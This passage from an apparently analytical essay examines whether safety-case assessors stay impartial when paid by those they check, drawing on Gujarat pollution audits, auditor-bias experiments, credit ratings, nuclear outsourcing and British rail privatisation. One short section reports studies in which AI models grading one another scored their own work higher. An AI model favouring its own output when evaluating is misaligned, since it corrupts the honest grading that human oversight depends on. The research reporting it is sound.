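But a checker does not need to know as much as the author. The author has to explain why the system is safe, whereas a competent outsider can often find a weak step in that explanation without being able to design the system. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor assume the worst, as financial auditors may do when they cannot obtain evidence. This would discourage a company from withholding what the auditor asks for.

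It does not help with evidence that the auditor has never heard of, such as Boeing's simulator test. An auditor is more likely to hear about such evidence through interviews with engineers and when the law protects employees who report problems. An assessor who used to work at the company might also know what to ask, but would be more likely to have friends or shares there.

### Whether a checker makes the author careless

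An engineer who knows that someone else will check the work may stop looking for faults too early, and the checker may assume the engineer was thorough.

Whether a checker is worth having depends on the size of this effect. Suppose an author working alone misses 10% of the hazards, and a checker finds 80% of whatever the author misses. If the author works just as hard as before, only 2% of the hazards get past both of them. The author would have to start missing half of the hazards for the two together to do as badly as the author did alone. But suppose the checker has three days and finds only 20% of what the author missed. The benefit disappears if the author's miss rate rises from 10% to just 12.5%. If the checker finds nothing, any relaxation by the author makes matters worse.

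The objection is therefore much stronger against hurried or superficial checks than against thorough ones. Regulators can reduce the problem by keeping the operator or developer legally responsible after a checker has approved the case. They can also record how many serious faults the checker finds and treat a high number as evidence that the author's own review was poor. This gives authors a reason to find faults first, but also to hide them from the checker.

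## Does payment change what assessors report?

People who would let a company hire its own assessor expect reputation and professional standards to keep the assessor honest. People who want a regulator to assign assessors think the client's money often has more influence than either. Economists, medical researchers and psychologists have measured how payment by an interested party affects experts' reports, and the best evidence comes from a trial of pollution auditors in India.

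### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution control board. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and a firm could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports, but regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had evidently skipped measurements.

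Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
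- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the odds.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors who came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Toward the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

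Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant that had not chosen it than at one that had, so the new rules did more than attract more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules, a drop that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if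 analysts cap the highest readings. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits whom. Every plant under the new rules got all four changes, so the trial could not show which mattered most. But when accuracy pay began, reported pollution at those plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

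### A worked example

Some invented numbers can show how the changes interact. Suppose an assessor has found a serious fault in a safety case. The author will withhold $30,000 of the fee if the assessor refuses approval, and will offer repeat business worth $200,000 in profit only if the assessor approves. A false approval has a 2% chance of coming to light, which would cost the assessor $1 million in penalties and lost clients. Approving the faulty case pays if

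*b* + *R* > *p* × *L*

where *b* is the part of the fee that depends on approval, *R* is the profit from repeat business, *p* is the chance of being caught and *L* is the loss if that happens. Here the left side is $230,000 and the right side is $20,000, so a false approval is worth $210,000.

A fixed fee makes *b* zero. Random assignment makes *R* zero, because the author no longer decides who gets the next job. Suppose re-checks raise *p* from 2% to 20%.

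| Change | Gain from false approval | Expected cost of being caught | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $230,000 | $20,000 | $210,000 |
| Fixed fee | $200,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| Re-checks | $230,000 | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| Random assignment | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Fixed fee and random assignment | $0 | $20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Random assignment and re-checks | $30,000 | $200,000 | −$170,000 |
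| All three | $0 | $200,000 | −$200,000 |

Random assignment has the largest effect, at $200,000, followed by re-checks at $180,000, but neither alone makes a false approval unprofitable. The ranking depends on the numbers used. If getting caught cost $2 million, re-checks would have the larger effect and would be enough on their own. The fixed fee has little effect here because most of the author's power comes from the next contract.

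An assessor can also approve a bad case without reading it, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod. Suppose a proper reading costs $40,000 in staff time and one case in four has a serious fault. With a fixed fee and random assignment, the assessor has no reason to please the author but may still not read the case, because without re-checks, signing it unread saves $40,000 and carries an expected penalty of only $5,000. Re-checks raise that penalty to $50,000, which makes reading worthwhile.

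### Experts who believe their own answers

The example assumes that assessors know when they are approving a bad case. Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known, since some had not taken the readings they reported. But experiments suggest that even people who are trying to be accurate make judgments that favor their client.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting problems. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. No money depended on their answers. The auditors also had good reason to be careful, since they had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse,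 and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In a further experiment, 112 members of the public played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned extra money if it came close to the panel's. These valuations averaged $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents. Some agents earned a fixed fee, some received a share of their client's gains and some could hope for further business, but how they were paid made no detectable difference to their private valuations. With only 56 agents, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

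The researchers then repeated the exercise with every agent on a fixed fee. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by about $1.1 million, but their valuations averaged $2.4 million above the panel's. Buyers' agents underestimated their bias by even more. About 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the panel's figure, but only 25% were.

Courtroom experts behave similarly. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score sexual offenders' risk of reoffending. All of them used the same files and standard scoring tools, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic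 Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert showed the bias and that most people in the field try to be objective.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals gradually come to side with their clients without noticing. Penalties do little to deter such people, and a fixed fee from the safety case's author would not help much either, since agents on fixed fees still took their client's side. The Gujarat rules went further by taking the choice of auditor and the payment away from the plant, so the auditor had less reason to see the plant as its client.

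### Sponsored drug and device studies

Companies that make drugs and medical devices pay for many of the studies that test them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. It found too little data to say whether sponsorship affects what studies report about harm.

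The sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments as carefully as other studies did, and more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A reviewer who checked only these methods would have missed the bias. The difference in results may have an innocent cause, because a company might pay mainly for trials of products it has good reason to expect will work. But that would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often.

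*Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2026 review of hand surgery, found positive results in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones in its main comparison. The ratio between those figures is 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's. The difference was not statistically significant, but the review may have had too few trials to confirm an effect of that size. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance for people planning trials, still uses Cochrane's estimate.

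A sponsor can also influence the evidence without changing anyone's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how companies can fund researchers whose questions already suit them. Google, Facebook and Twitter supported work on labels and "nudges" to stop users from sharing bad content, which directs attention to users' behavior and away from the design of the platforms. The research as a whole can be lopsided even if every researcher is honest. Whoever writes a safety case could do the same by hiring an assessor known to care about cyberattacks and take little interest in how tired operators behave.

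### Credit ratings

A credit rating is closer to a safety assessment than a pollution reading is, because a rating agency gives an opinion about an unlikely event, a borrower's failure to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating and wants a high one, because lenders charge highly rated borrowers less interest.

Investors used to pay for bond ratings, until Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while it alone charged borrowers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, worth some $51,000 a year in lower interest to a borrower at the time. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the borrower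 probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

A rating can be higher without being less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by borrowers became better at predicting defaults, and at predicting them early, relative to agencies paid by investors. One possible reason is that borrowers tell more to an agency they have hired. Safety assessors also depend on what a safety case's author is willing to show them, so a rule that stopped authors from choosing their assessors might make authors less forthcoming unless it also gave assessors a right to see records.

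More recent evidence is harder to explain by better information. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. Under one Disney loan from 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A− could have cost about $225,000 a year. An agency that ignored its client's interests would have been equally willing to make either downgrade. But when the cost of a downgrade to the client was one standard deviation higher, the quarterly chance of a downgrade was 0.67 percentage points lower, a drop of about 25%. The pattern holds within individual loans over time, so it does not arise merely because stronger companies choose such loans. The agencies also did not seem to know good news about these clients, which did no better afterward than other borrowers.

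The pattern stayed much the same from 2001 to 2016, although the 2008 financial crisis damaged the agencies' reputations and exposed them to lawsuits. Herpfer and Maturana also found no improvement after the agencies settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage investments. If reputation and occasional penalties were enough to keep paid assessors impartial, the pattern should have weakened.

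Going back to charging investors would not guarantee neutral ratings. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which people's ratings leaned toward the position of the investor who was their client. They leaned less when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could be expected to scrutinize the rating. A customer that hires a safety assessor and needs the system soon is in much the same situation as the client investor.

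### Paid evaluations of AI

No study appears to have measured whether a developer's payment changes what an AI evaluator finds. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that AI companies control the terms of outside evaluation, which is grounds for suspicion. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Nobody knows whether evaluators paid by the developers would have found fewer.

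Researchers would struggle to make the comparison using published results. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download, and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Only 12 had results from both their developer and someone else. Of the reported MMLU-Pro scores, 98% lacked the test setup details an outsider would need to verify them.

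The evidence on medical AI products has a similar gap. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of devices that analyze images of the eye, only 38% of which were independent of the manufacturer. It did not examine whether the manufacturers' studies were more favorable to the devices. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) shows that industry-funded papers cite one another slightly more than expected, but it does not show that they favor their funders.

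*One prompt is not enough* (2026) provides some evidence about developers' own tests. It tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with many reasonable wordings of the same instruction. Most of the scores that developers had published were above the model's median score across these wordings. A developer could produce this pattern innocently, by reporting the wording that had worked best during development. Whoever writes a safety case makes similar choices, such as which years of service data to count.

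AI assessors have no fee to protect, but using them would not necessarily remove the problem. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models graded one another's conversations, and each scored its own work higher than its ability and general leniency would predict, by 2.6 points on average. But *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found almost no favoritism when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 graded Claude models alongside others.

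### Re-checking a safety argument

The Gujarat trial worked partly because a second engineer could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney ten days later. Some statements in a safety case can be re-checked in the same way. Someone without specialist training could have checked whether the Nimrod's dry bay had a fire suppression system and counted the open hazards. Random re-checks of such statements would probably have exposed several of the errors in the Nimrod safety case.

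A claim about a rare accident is harder to check against operating experience. Suppose a manufacturer says that a failure will occur less than once in *N* hours, and the system has run for *T* hours without one. If the true rate were exactly one in *N*, the chance of seeing no failures would be about *e*^(−*T*/*N*), which falls to 5% only when *T* is about three times *N*. To support a claim of less than one failure in a billion flight hours, engineers would therefore need about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet flying a million hours a year would take 3,000 years to accumulate them. Until then, a second assessor can only examine the same argument and give another opinion, and if the two assessors disagree, either could be right.

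This weakens re-checks in the worked example, where they raised the chance of being caught by 18 percentage points, from 2% to 20%. If the second assessor recognizes a bad argument only one time in six, the rise is just three points, to 5%. An assessor with a fixed fee and a random assignment still gains nothing by approving a fault it has found. But the expected penalty for signing without reading falls from $50,000 to $12,500, well below the $40,000 cost of reading. Random assignment therefore transfers to safety cases better than re-checks do, but it does little to make lazy assessors read the case.

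Random assignment may be harder to use for complex systems. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all able to measure the same few pollutants. A complex system may have only a handful of qualified assessors, who need months to learn how it works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in such settings should last longer than a year, but that also gives the assessor and the safety case's author more time to become friends.

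The plants in Gujarat also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the board had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. A safety regulator that never refuses permission might get more truthful reports from better assessors without any change in the systems they assess. Because auditing in Gujarat was so bad to begin with, the same reforms would probably achieve less in an industry where most assessors already carry out their assessments.

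### A test with planted faults

None of these studies compares safety cases by who wrote them or who paid the assessor. A regulator could make that comparison by giving assessors copies of real safety cases in which engineers had planted faults, such as a false statement about insulation, a missing hazard or an accident rate that the data contradict. The regulator would know which faults the assessors should find, whereas accidents are too rare to show whether an assessment was right. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it.

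The regulator would randomly divide qualified assessors into four groups. In two groups, the company that wrote the case would choose and pay the assessor and could offer more work. In the other two, the regulator would assign the assessor and pay a fixed fee from a pool. One group under each arrangement would know that a second assessor might re-check its report. This design would separate the effect of assignment and pay from the effect of re-checks, which the Gujarat trial could not do. The assessors would have to believe that the job was real, as the forensic experts did, and no actual decision should depend on the altered copies.

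The main measure would be the share of planted faults that each assessor reported. The researchers would also count false alarms, so that an assessor could not do well by objecting to everything, and record whether the assessor approved the case. If assessors hired by the author found half the faults and assigned assessors found 65%, the researchers would need about 170 planted faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten faults in each copy, that means at least 17 assessments per group, and probably more, since an assessor who misses one fault is likely to miss others.

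A companion experiment could test whether safety case authors report the defects they find. Engineers would first plant several harmless defects in a small system, such as a hospital's backup power supply. An operator, a manufacturer and a consultant would then each write a safety case for that system, and researchers would compare the number of defects each author found with the number reported in the finished case.

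## Can a customer check work it has contracted out?

A customer that can recognize a bad safety case has less reason to worry about the motives of the contractor who wrote it. Defenders of outsourcing therefore argue that a company can safely buy a safety case if it remains an intelligent customer, able to judge the work it has paid for. This argument only works if the buyer is separate from the author, so it doesn't apply to AI developers that write safety cases for their own models.

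### How the idea developed

British nuclear inspectors had little need for the idea while the state owned the power stations, because the operators employed plenty of experts. In 1996 the government privatized the newer stations as British Energy. Its two operating companies then cut staff and relied more on contractors, so the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, had to decide how much expertise a company could lose and still hold a nuclear license.

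In a 1999 audit of British Energy, the inspectors reasoned from the license holder's liability. Under a 1965 act, a license holder must pay for injury and damage from a nuclear accident on its site, up to a limit, even if it was not at fault, and it cannot pass this liability to anyone else. The inspectors concluded that it had to control the site through its own staff, who therefore had to understand whatever its contractors did. Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American anti-nuclear group, submitted the audit to US regulators to oppose the transfer of a reactor's license to a company that British Energy half owned.

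According to an appendix to the audit, the customer's experts should know what is in a safety case, notice what is missing, and spot where the case no longer matches the plant. To identify such experts, the inspectors suggested asking whether they could do the work themselves if the contractor disappeared, and when they last did it.

ONR's current definition, in its July 2024 guidance, requires an organization to be able "to understand where and when work is needed", to specify that work and set suitable standards for it, to supervise and control it, and to review, evaluate and accept the result. The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, which ONR quotes, covers only specifying a product or service and assessing it afterward. A customer could meet the international definition and still fail to notice that it needed a safety case, or leave the contractor unsupervised until the report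 was finished.

### What the customer has to do

Suppose a nuclear site fits a stronger motor to a crane that lifts used fuel. Before the site hires a contractor to revise the crane's safety case, someone there has to realize that the new motor affects the case, and the site has to decide whether to do the revision itself. ONR expects the site to have a policy for such decisions that does not let commercial considerations override safety.

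Next, the site has to specify the work. If it forgets to mention that the crane sometimes carries loads over a cooling pipe, a competent contractor may write a safety case that is otherwise sound but doesn't cover that route. The site also has to choose the contractor, and should look at the people who will do the work as well as the firm bidding for it. ONR wants contractors' staff, including subcontractors' staff and people who write documents off site, to be as well qualified as the site's own staff would be in the same role.

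While the work is under way, the site supervises it, checking that the contractor has the right maintenance records and is using a suitable method. At the end, a technical review has to establish whether the assumptions are true of this crane and what the analysis leaves uncertain. The site then has to accept the case, send it back or set a lower limit on the loads. ONR expects the license holder to be able to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator, which would be difficult without reading it closely.

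An early mistake makes the later tasks harder. A reviewer who does not know about the cooling pipe will compare the report with the specification and find that they agree. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod project team had failed to act as an intelligent customer "at any stage".

### How a customer loses the ability

British Energy's two companies planned to reduce staff and workload together. At the English company, the staff left but the workload did not fall as expected. The company filled the gaps with contractors, including former employees who had just taken voluntary severance. In some important safety areas, the remaining staff had to supervise the contractors on top of their own work.

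The cuts left some nuclear specialties with a single expert. Some experts resigned, and the company struggled to replace them. At one point it had only one specialist in graphite, which makes up the core of its gas-cooled reactors, before managers arranged to spread that knowledge to others. Nobody had worked out the minimum set of skills the company needed, so managers could not tell when they had cut too far.

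As a safeguard, the company required managers to meet certain conditions before an employee left, such as training a replacement. The inspectors found that in some cases "provide a trained replacement" had become "provide training", a commitment managers could leave open indefinitely. They also found that managers had signed some approvals after the employee had left.

British Energy's directors said they would ensure that no contractor knew more about a subject than the license holders did. But the Scottish company's register of qualified people listed only contractors for some technical subjects, and nobody for at least one.

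A customer in this position may still receive every report it has paid for, but its reviewers have less time for each one. They are likely to read the summary, which the contractor wrote, and skim the rest. A reviewer who has not done similar work for years may not know which parts of the report need closer checking. The customer can then approve reports on schedule without anyone having examined the safety argument.

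The audit team interviewed more than 250 people and found no immediate danger at the power stations. Staff cared about safety, and the inspectors saw no sign that anyone was suppressing problems. Some groups thought the cuts had made them more effective. The inspectors still required both companies to stop cutting staff until they could predict their workload reliably and show that further cuts would not harm safety. The regulator also added a license condition on controlling changes to staffing and organization that might affect safety.

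Inspectors had reached similar conclusions a year earlier at Dounreay, a Scottish nuclear site run by the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA). In May 1998 a digger cut a power cable, leaving the area that handled nuclear fuel without power for 16 hours. The regulators began an audit, and a minister told Parliament that its remit included "the effects of contractorisation" (Hansard (1998)). The regulators suspected that UKAEA had been operating plants "without clear knowledge of some of the risks", according to The Irish Times' *`Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*. The Independent reported that Laurence Williams, the chief inspector, thought UKAEA depended too much on contractors for key functions, though he declared the site "currently safe".

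The regulators blamed organizational changes that had brought in more contract staff, lost experienced workers and blurred responsibility for safety, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They made 143 recommendations, of which 89 were complete by the time of their final report. Much of the rest concerned waste and decommissioning work that would take decades (Nuclear Engineering International).

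Outsourcing and staff losses happened together, so neither audit can separate their effects. Inspectors also chose these sites because they were already worried about them, so the findings are not evidence of how common the problem is. But they show that an operator can lose much of its ability to check contractors while its plants still appear safe. ONR says that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010 and to problems building new reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland.

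Some operators have never been able to check the work they contract out. Before a new plant is built, its designer usually knows the most about it. ONR accepts this, but tells inspectors not to count the designer as part of the operator's own safety capability.

### Signs of the loss

Before the 1999 audit, inspectors had noticed that British Energy's safety reviews were sometimes poor, its promised modifications were late, and some of its technical advice was weak. They had followed up each problem separately, but problems came up so often that the inspectors began to suspect a common cause. A regulator that records such problems separately could miss the pattern.

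Staffing records can show the loss earlier. An inspector can look for subjects with only one expert, or with none on the company's payroll, and for former employees who have returned as contractors. The inspector can also check overtime, but official figures may understate it. Both British Energy companies recorded fewer hours than people worked, so neither knew how much effort its remaining staff needed to keep up.

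Another sign is that staff cannot explain their role as a customer. At the English company, which used contractors heavily, the inspectors found that only one manager had anything about this role formally written down. A customer also cannot judge whether the people who wrote its analysis were competent if it does not know who they were. The inspectors urged the company to check what work one of its long-term partners was passing to subcontractors and whether the subcontractors were qualified.

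### What a contract can settle

A contract can secure the information and access a customer needs to judge a safety case, but it cannot supply the necessary knowledge. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022) says a contract should state the safety requirements, the division of work between the ministry and the contractor, and the arrangements for accepting risk. It should also require safety data in a form the ministry can audit, and give the ministry's safety authorities access to the contractor. Without that access, a customer that became suspicious partway through the work might have to wait for the finished report.

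Under the guidance, project teams may also ask bidders for the résumés of their safety staff and should reject any bidder shown by the evidence not to be competent. Ideally, each bidder submits a draft safety management plan, which the two sides agree before signing the contract. In a sample questionnaire, bidders state whether regulators have taken enforcement action against them and whether they will use subcontractors for safety work. They also propose an independent safety auditor and show that the auditor is independent of the main contractor. Under the ministry's 2023 standard, only the ministry may appoint the auditor, but a team that simply accepted the bidder's suggestion would let the contractor influence who checked its work.

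A contract might forbid fuel pipes within a set distance of a hot duct, and an inspector could check this with a tape measure. The Ministry of Defence considers such fixed rules easier to put in contracts and less likely to be relaxed under pressure on schedules or resources. But they may not suit new technology, and a contractor that has complied with them has little reason to look for further improvements. The ministry also uses numerical targets, such as a maximum probability of death per operating hour, but says projects generally cannot show that they have met them. A customer therefore has to base payment on something it can check sooner than the accident rate.

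### Paying for 100 hazards

In its questionnaire, the ministry asks bidders whether they will link all their safety work to project milestones. Milestones often trigger payments, so the requirements for reaching one matter.

In an invented example, a customer agrees to pay £400,000 for a safety case covering 100 hazards. Sixty are simple and cost the contractor £2,000 each to analyze. The other 40 are hard and cost £6,000 each. Analyzing all 100 properly costs £360,000, which leaves a profit of £40,000. The contractor could instead deliver the case with the 40 hard hazards open, or close each of them for £500 with a sentence calling it "not credible".

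The customer could pay the whole sum on delivery, pay £4,000 for each closed hazard, or pay the whole sum once an independent reviewer accepts the case. The table shows the contractor's profit, assuming the customer never recovers a payment.

| What the contractor does with the 40 hard hazards | Payment on delivery | Payment per closed hazard | Payment after independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
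| Analyzes them properly | £40,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Leaves them open | £280,000 | £120,000 | A loss of £120,000 until it finishes them, then £40,000 |
| Closes them with a sentence each | £260,000 | £260,000 | £260,000 if the reviewer accepts, £20,000 if it has to redo them |

A contractor paid on delivery saves £240,000 by stopping early and leaving the hard hazards unresolved. It then has a reason not to draw attention to them until it has been paid.

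Payment per closed hazard removes most of that reward but makes false closures far more profitable than leaving hazards open. A false closure may be worse for safety, because anyone who reads the hazard log can at least see that an open hazard is unresolved. The contractor also loses £2,000 on every hard hazard it analyzes properly. If the contract lets it add hazards, it can split one simple hazard into three and collect £12,000.

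Payment after independent review makes it pointless to leave hazards visibly open, but it can encourage the contractor to submit weak work and let the reviewer find the faults. A contractor that falsely records hazards as closed loses only £20,000 if the reviewer rejects the closures, and gains an extra £220,000 if the reviewer accepts them. It therefore gains money on average unless the reviewer catches false closures more than about 92% of the time. If the reviewer catches them half the time, the customer would need to charge £200,000 for a rejected submission to remove the incentive. Few contractors would accept such a term without raising their price, although fear of losing future work might restrain them at lower cost to the customer.

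A good reviewer can do better than 92% without reading everything. Someone who examines ten hazards at random, and recognizes a false closure on sight, has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 40 false closures. But if the contractor has falsely closed only three, a random sample of ten misses all of them about 73% of the time. The reviewer should therefore examine every hazard that could destroy the system, including those the contractor rated improbable, and sample the rest.

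Payment after review is the best of the three arrangements if the customer chooses a competent reviewer and gives them enough time. If the reviewer is careless, this arrangement offers little more protection than payment on delivery. A customer that needs the system in service can also weaken the review by pressing for approval.

### Could the customer have done the work itself?

Critics of outsourcing object that a customer able to check everything could have written the safety case itself. In their two questions from 1999, the inspectors similarly treated the ability to do the work as evidence of the ability to judge it. If a customer can do the work, hiring a contractor may add only expense and a conflict of interest.

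Defenders reply that checking takes fewer people than writing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that writing the case for 100 hazards takes 500 working days. A reviewer might spend half a day on each hazard and two more days on each of the 20 most serious. The customer would then need 90 working days for the review, less than a fifth of the time spent writing.

ONR partly agrees with the defenders. It says a license holder that hires contractors to prepare a safety case need not know enough to do the detailed analysis itself, provided it understands the analysis's limitations and can challenge the work. Even the 1999 appendix accepted that in-house experts might not be able to do some jobs themselves, as long as they could specify and lead them.

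But checking does not reduce the range of expertise the customer needs. If the 100 hazards involve fire, structures, software and six other subjects, it needs expertise in all nine, whether the work takes 500 days or 90. With only about ten days of checking in each subject, it will be tempted to keep one expert or none, as British Energy did. Those experts also need practice, and the 1999 appendix warned that people lose track of key details without "hands on" work. A customer that contracts out all its analysis may have good reviewers for a few years and poor ones after that. It can slow the decline by keeping some analysis in-house, as British Energy's English company did with the accident probability studies for its one pressurized water reactor.

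Outsourcing is therefore easier to defend when the customer lacks time than when it lacks knowledge. A company that understands fire risks but has too few engineers can hire a contractor and check the work. A company with nobody who understands fire risks can't. It could pay a second firm to check, and ONR even lets contractors embedded in the site's own organization act as the intelligent customer. But somebody still has to judge whether the second firm has done its job, and the MOD failed to do this when it relied on QinetiQ.

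### Evidence that a customer is intelligent enough

Written procedures are weak evidence of how well a company manages its work. In 1997 and early 1998, inspectors examined how British Energy's companies managed their staff cuts and found the arrangements generally acceptable. In 1999 they looked at the results and found flaws in both the arrangements and how managers had applied them. The process was leaving important subjects with only one expert, and the regulator would have approved it if it had stopped at the first inspection.

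An inspector can learn more by choosing one finished contract and asking the customer to explain it from the beginning. ONR suggests asking how the customer knew it needed outside help, how it derived the specification, why it chose that contractor and how it judged the quality of the work. The inspector should put these questions to the people who managed the contract. ONR regards the license holder's board as the ultimate intelligent customer, so the inspector can also ask directors how they know the company still has enough experts.

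For each technical subject in the safety case, the customer should be able to name someone who can review the work, and to say when that person last did a similar analysis. It should also have a plausible plan for what to do if it loses that person or the contractor. If the plan is to replace its only graphite expert by recruiting another, the inspector can ask how long recruitment took last time.

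The best evidence that a customer can check contracted work is a record of serious mistakes it found and made contractors correct. A customer that has never found one may have excellent contractors or poor reviewers. To find out which, it could have its own staff analyze five of the 100 hazards before they see the contractor's answers. If their answers differ from the contractor's, the staff should be able to explain why and say which is right. Staff who cannot attempt the analysis may still be able to challenge the contractor's method and data, as ONR allows. But the customer should have to demonstrate that they can, using a report with known faults, before it signs off the real one.

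## What happened when British railway safety was divided among contractors?

British Energy lost expertise as employees left, whereas ministers deliberately broke up British Rail, the state company that ran both track and trains. From April 1994 they divided it into about 100 organizations and privatized them, according to *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007). Railtrack took over the track and signals in 1994, and the government sold it to investors in 1996. Passenger train operators competed for franchises and leased their trains from other companies. Engineering firms worked for Railtrack under contract, some inspecting and repairing the track (maintenance) and others replacing it when it wore out (renewal).

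In *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, the railway engineer Roger Kemp writes that before privatization, the chairman of the British Rail Board ultimately answered for the safety of the whole railway, and every department could consult the same specialists at a technical center in Derby. After privatization, according to Kemp, no single person or organization was accountable for overall safety. For many questions about how wheels and rails affect each other, the lines of responsibility met only in the transport ministry.

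### Who accepted whose safety case

Ministers relied on safety cases to hold the divided railway together. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* (1994) set out this procedure:

1. Railtrack wrote a safety case for its infrastructure and sent it to HSE. Until HSE accepted it, Railtrack could not accept anyone else's.
2. Each train operator wrote its own case and sent it to Railtrack, which had to accept it at least 28 days before the trains started running.
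3. Railtrack recorded how it had scrutinized the case and sent HSE a copy of any case it accepted.
4. If Railtrack refused a case or took unreasonably long over it, the operator could take it to the Secretary of State.
5. The operator had to follow its accepted case, review it at least every three years and get approval for any major change.

HSE and Railtrack applied different tests. HSE had to be satisfied with "the case for health and safety made out in" Railtrack's document. Railtrack had to consider only the operator's procedures that affected Railtrack's own legal duties, and decide whether it could meet those duties if everyone followed their written procedures. Nobody had to accept an operator's other procedures, although HSE could still enforce general safety law.

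Train operators paid Railtrack to use the track, so Railtrack lost income if it turned one away. It also had a reason to push costs onto them. If drivers kept missing a badly placed signal, Railtrack could ask the operator to train them better instead of paying to move the signal. An operator could appeal against a refusal, but nobody could appeal against an acceptance that was too lenient. In Railtrack's defense, it knew better than any single operator how all the trains would share a line, and it would suffer too if one of them crashed.

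The regulations did not require maintenance and renewal contractors to write safety cases, but did require them to cooperate with the railway companies as far as necessary. Even when a contractor took control of a stretch of line to repair it, the regulations treated Railtrack as the controller. The people who looked at the rails every week worked under a safety case that another company had written. Railtrack could know what they saw only if they reported it and somebody at Railtrack understood the report.

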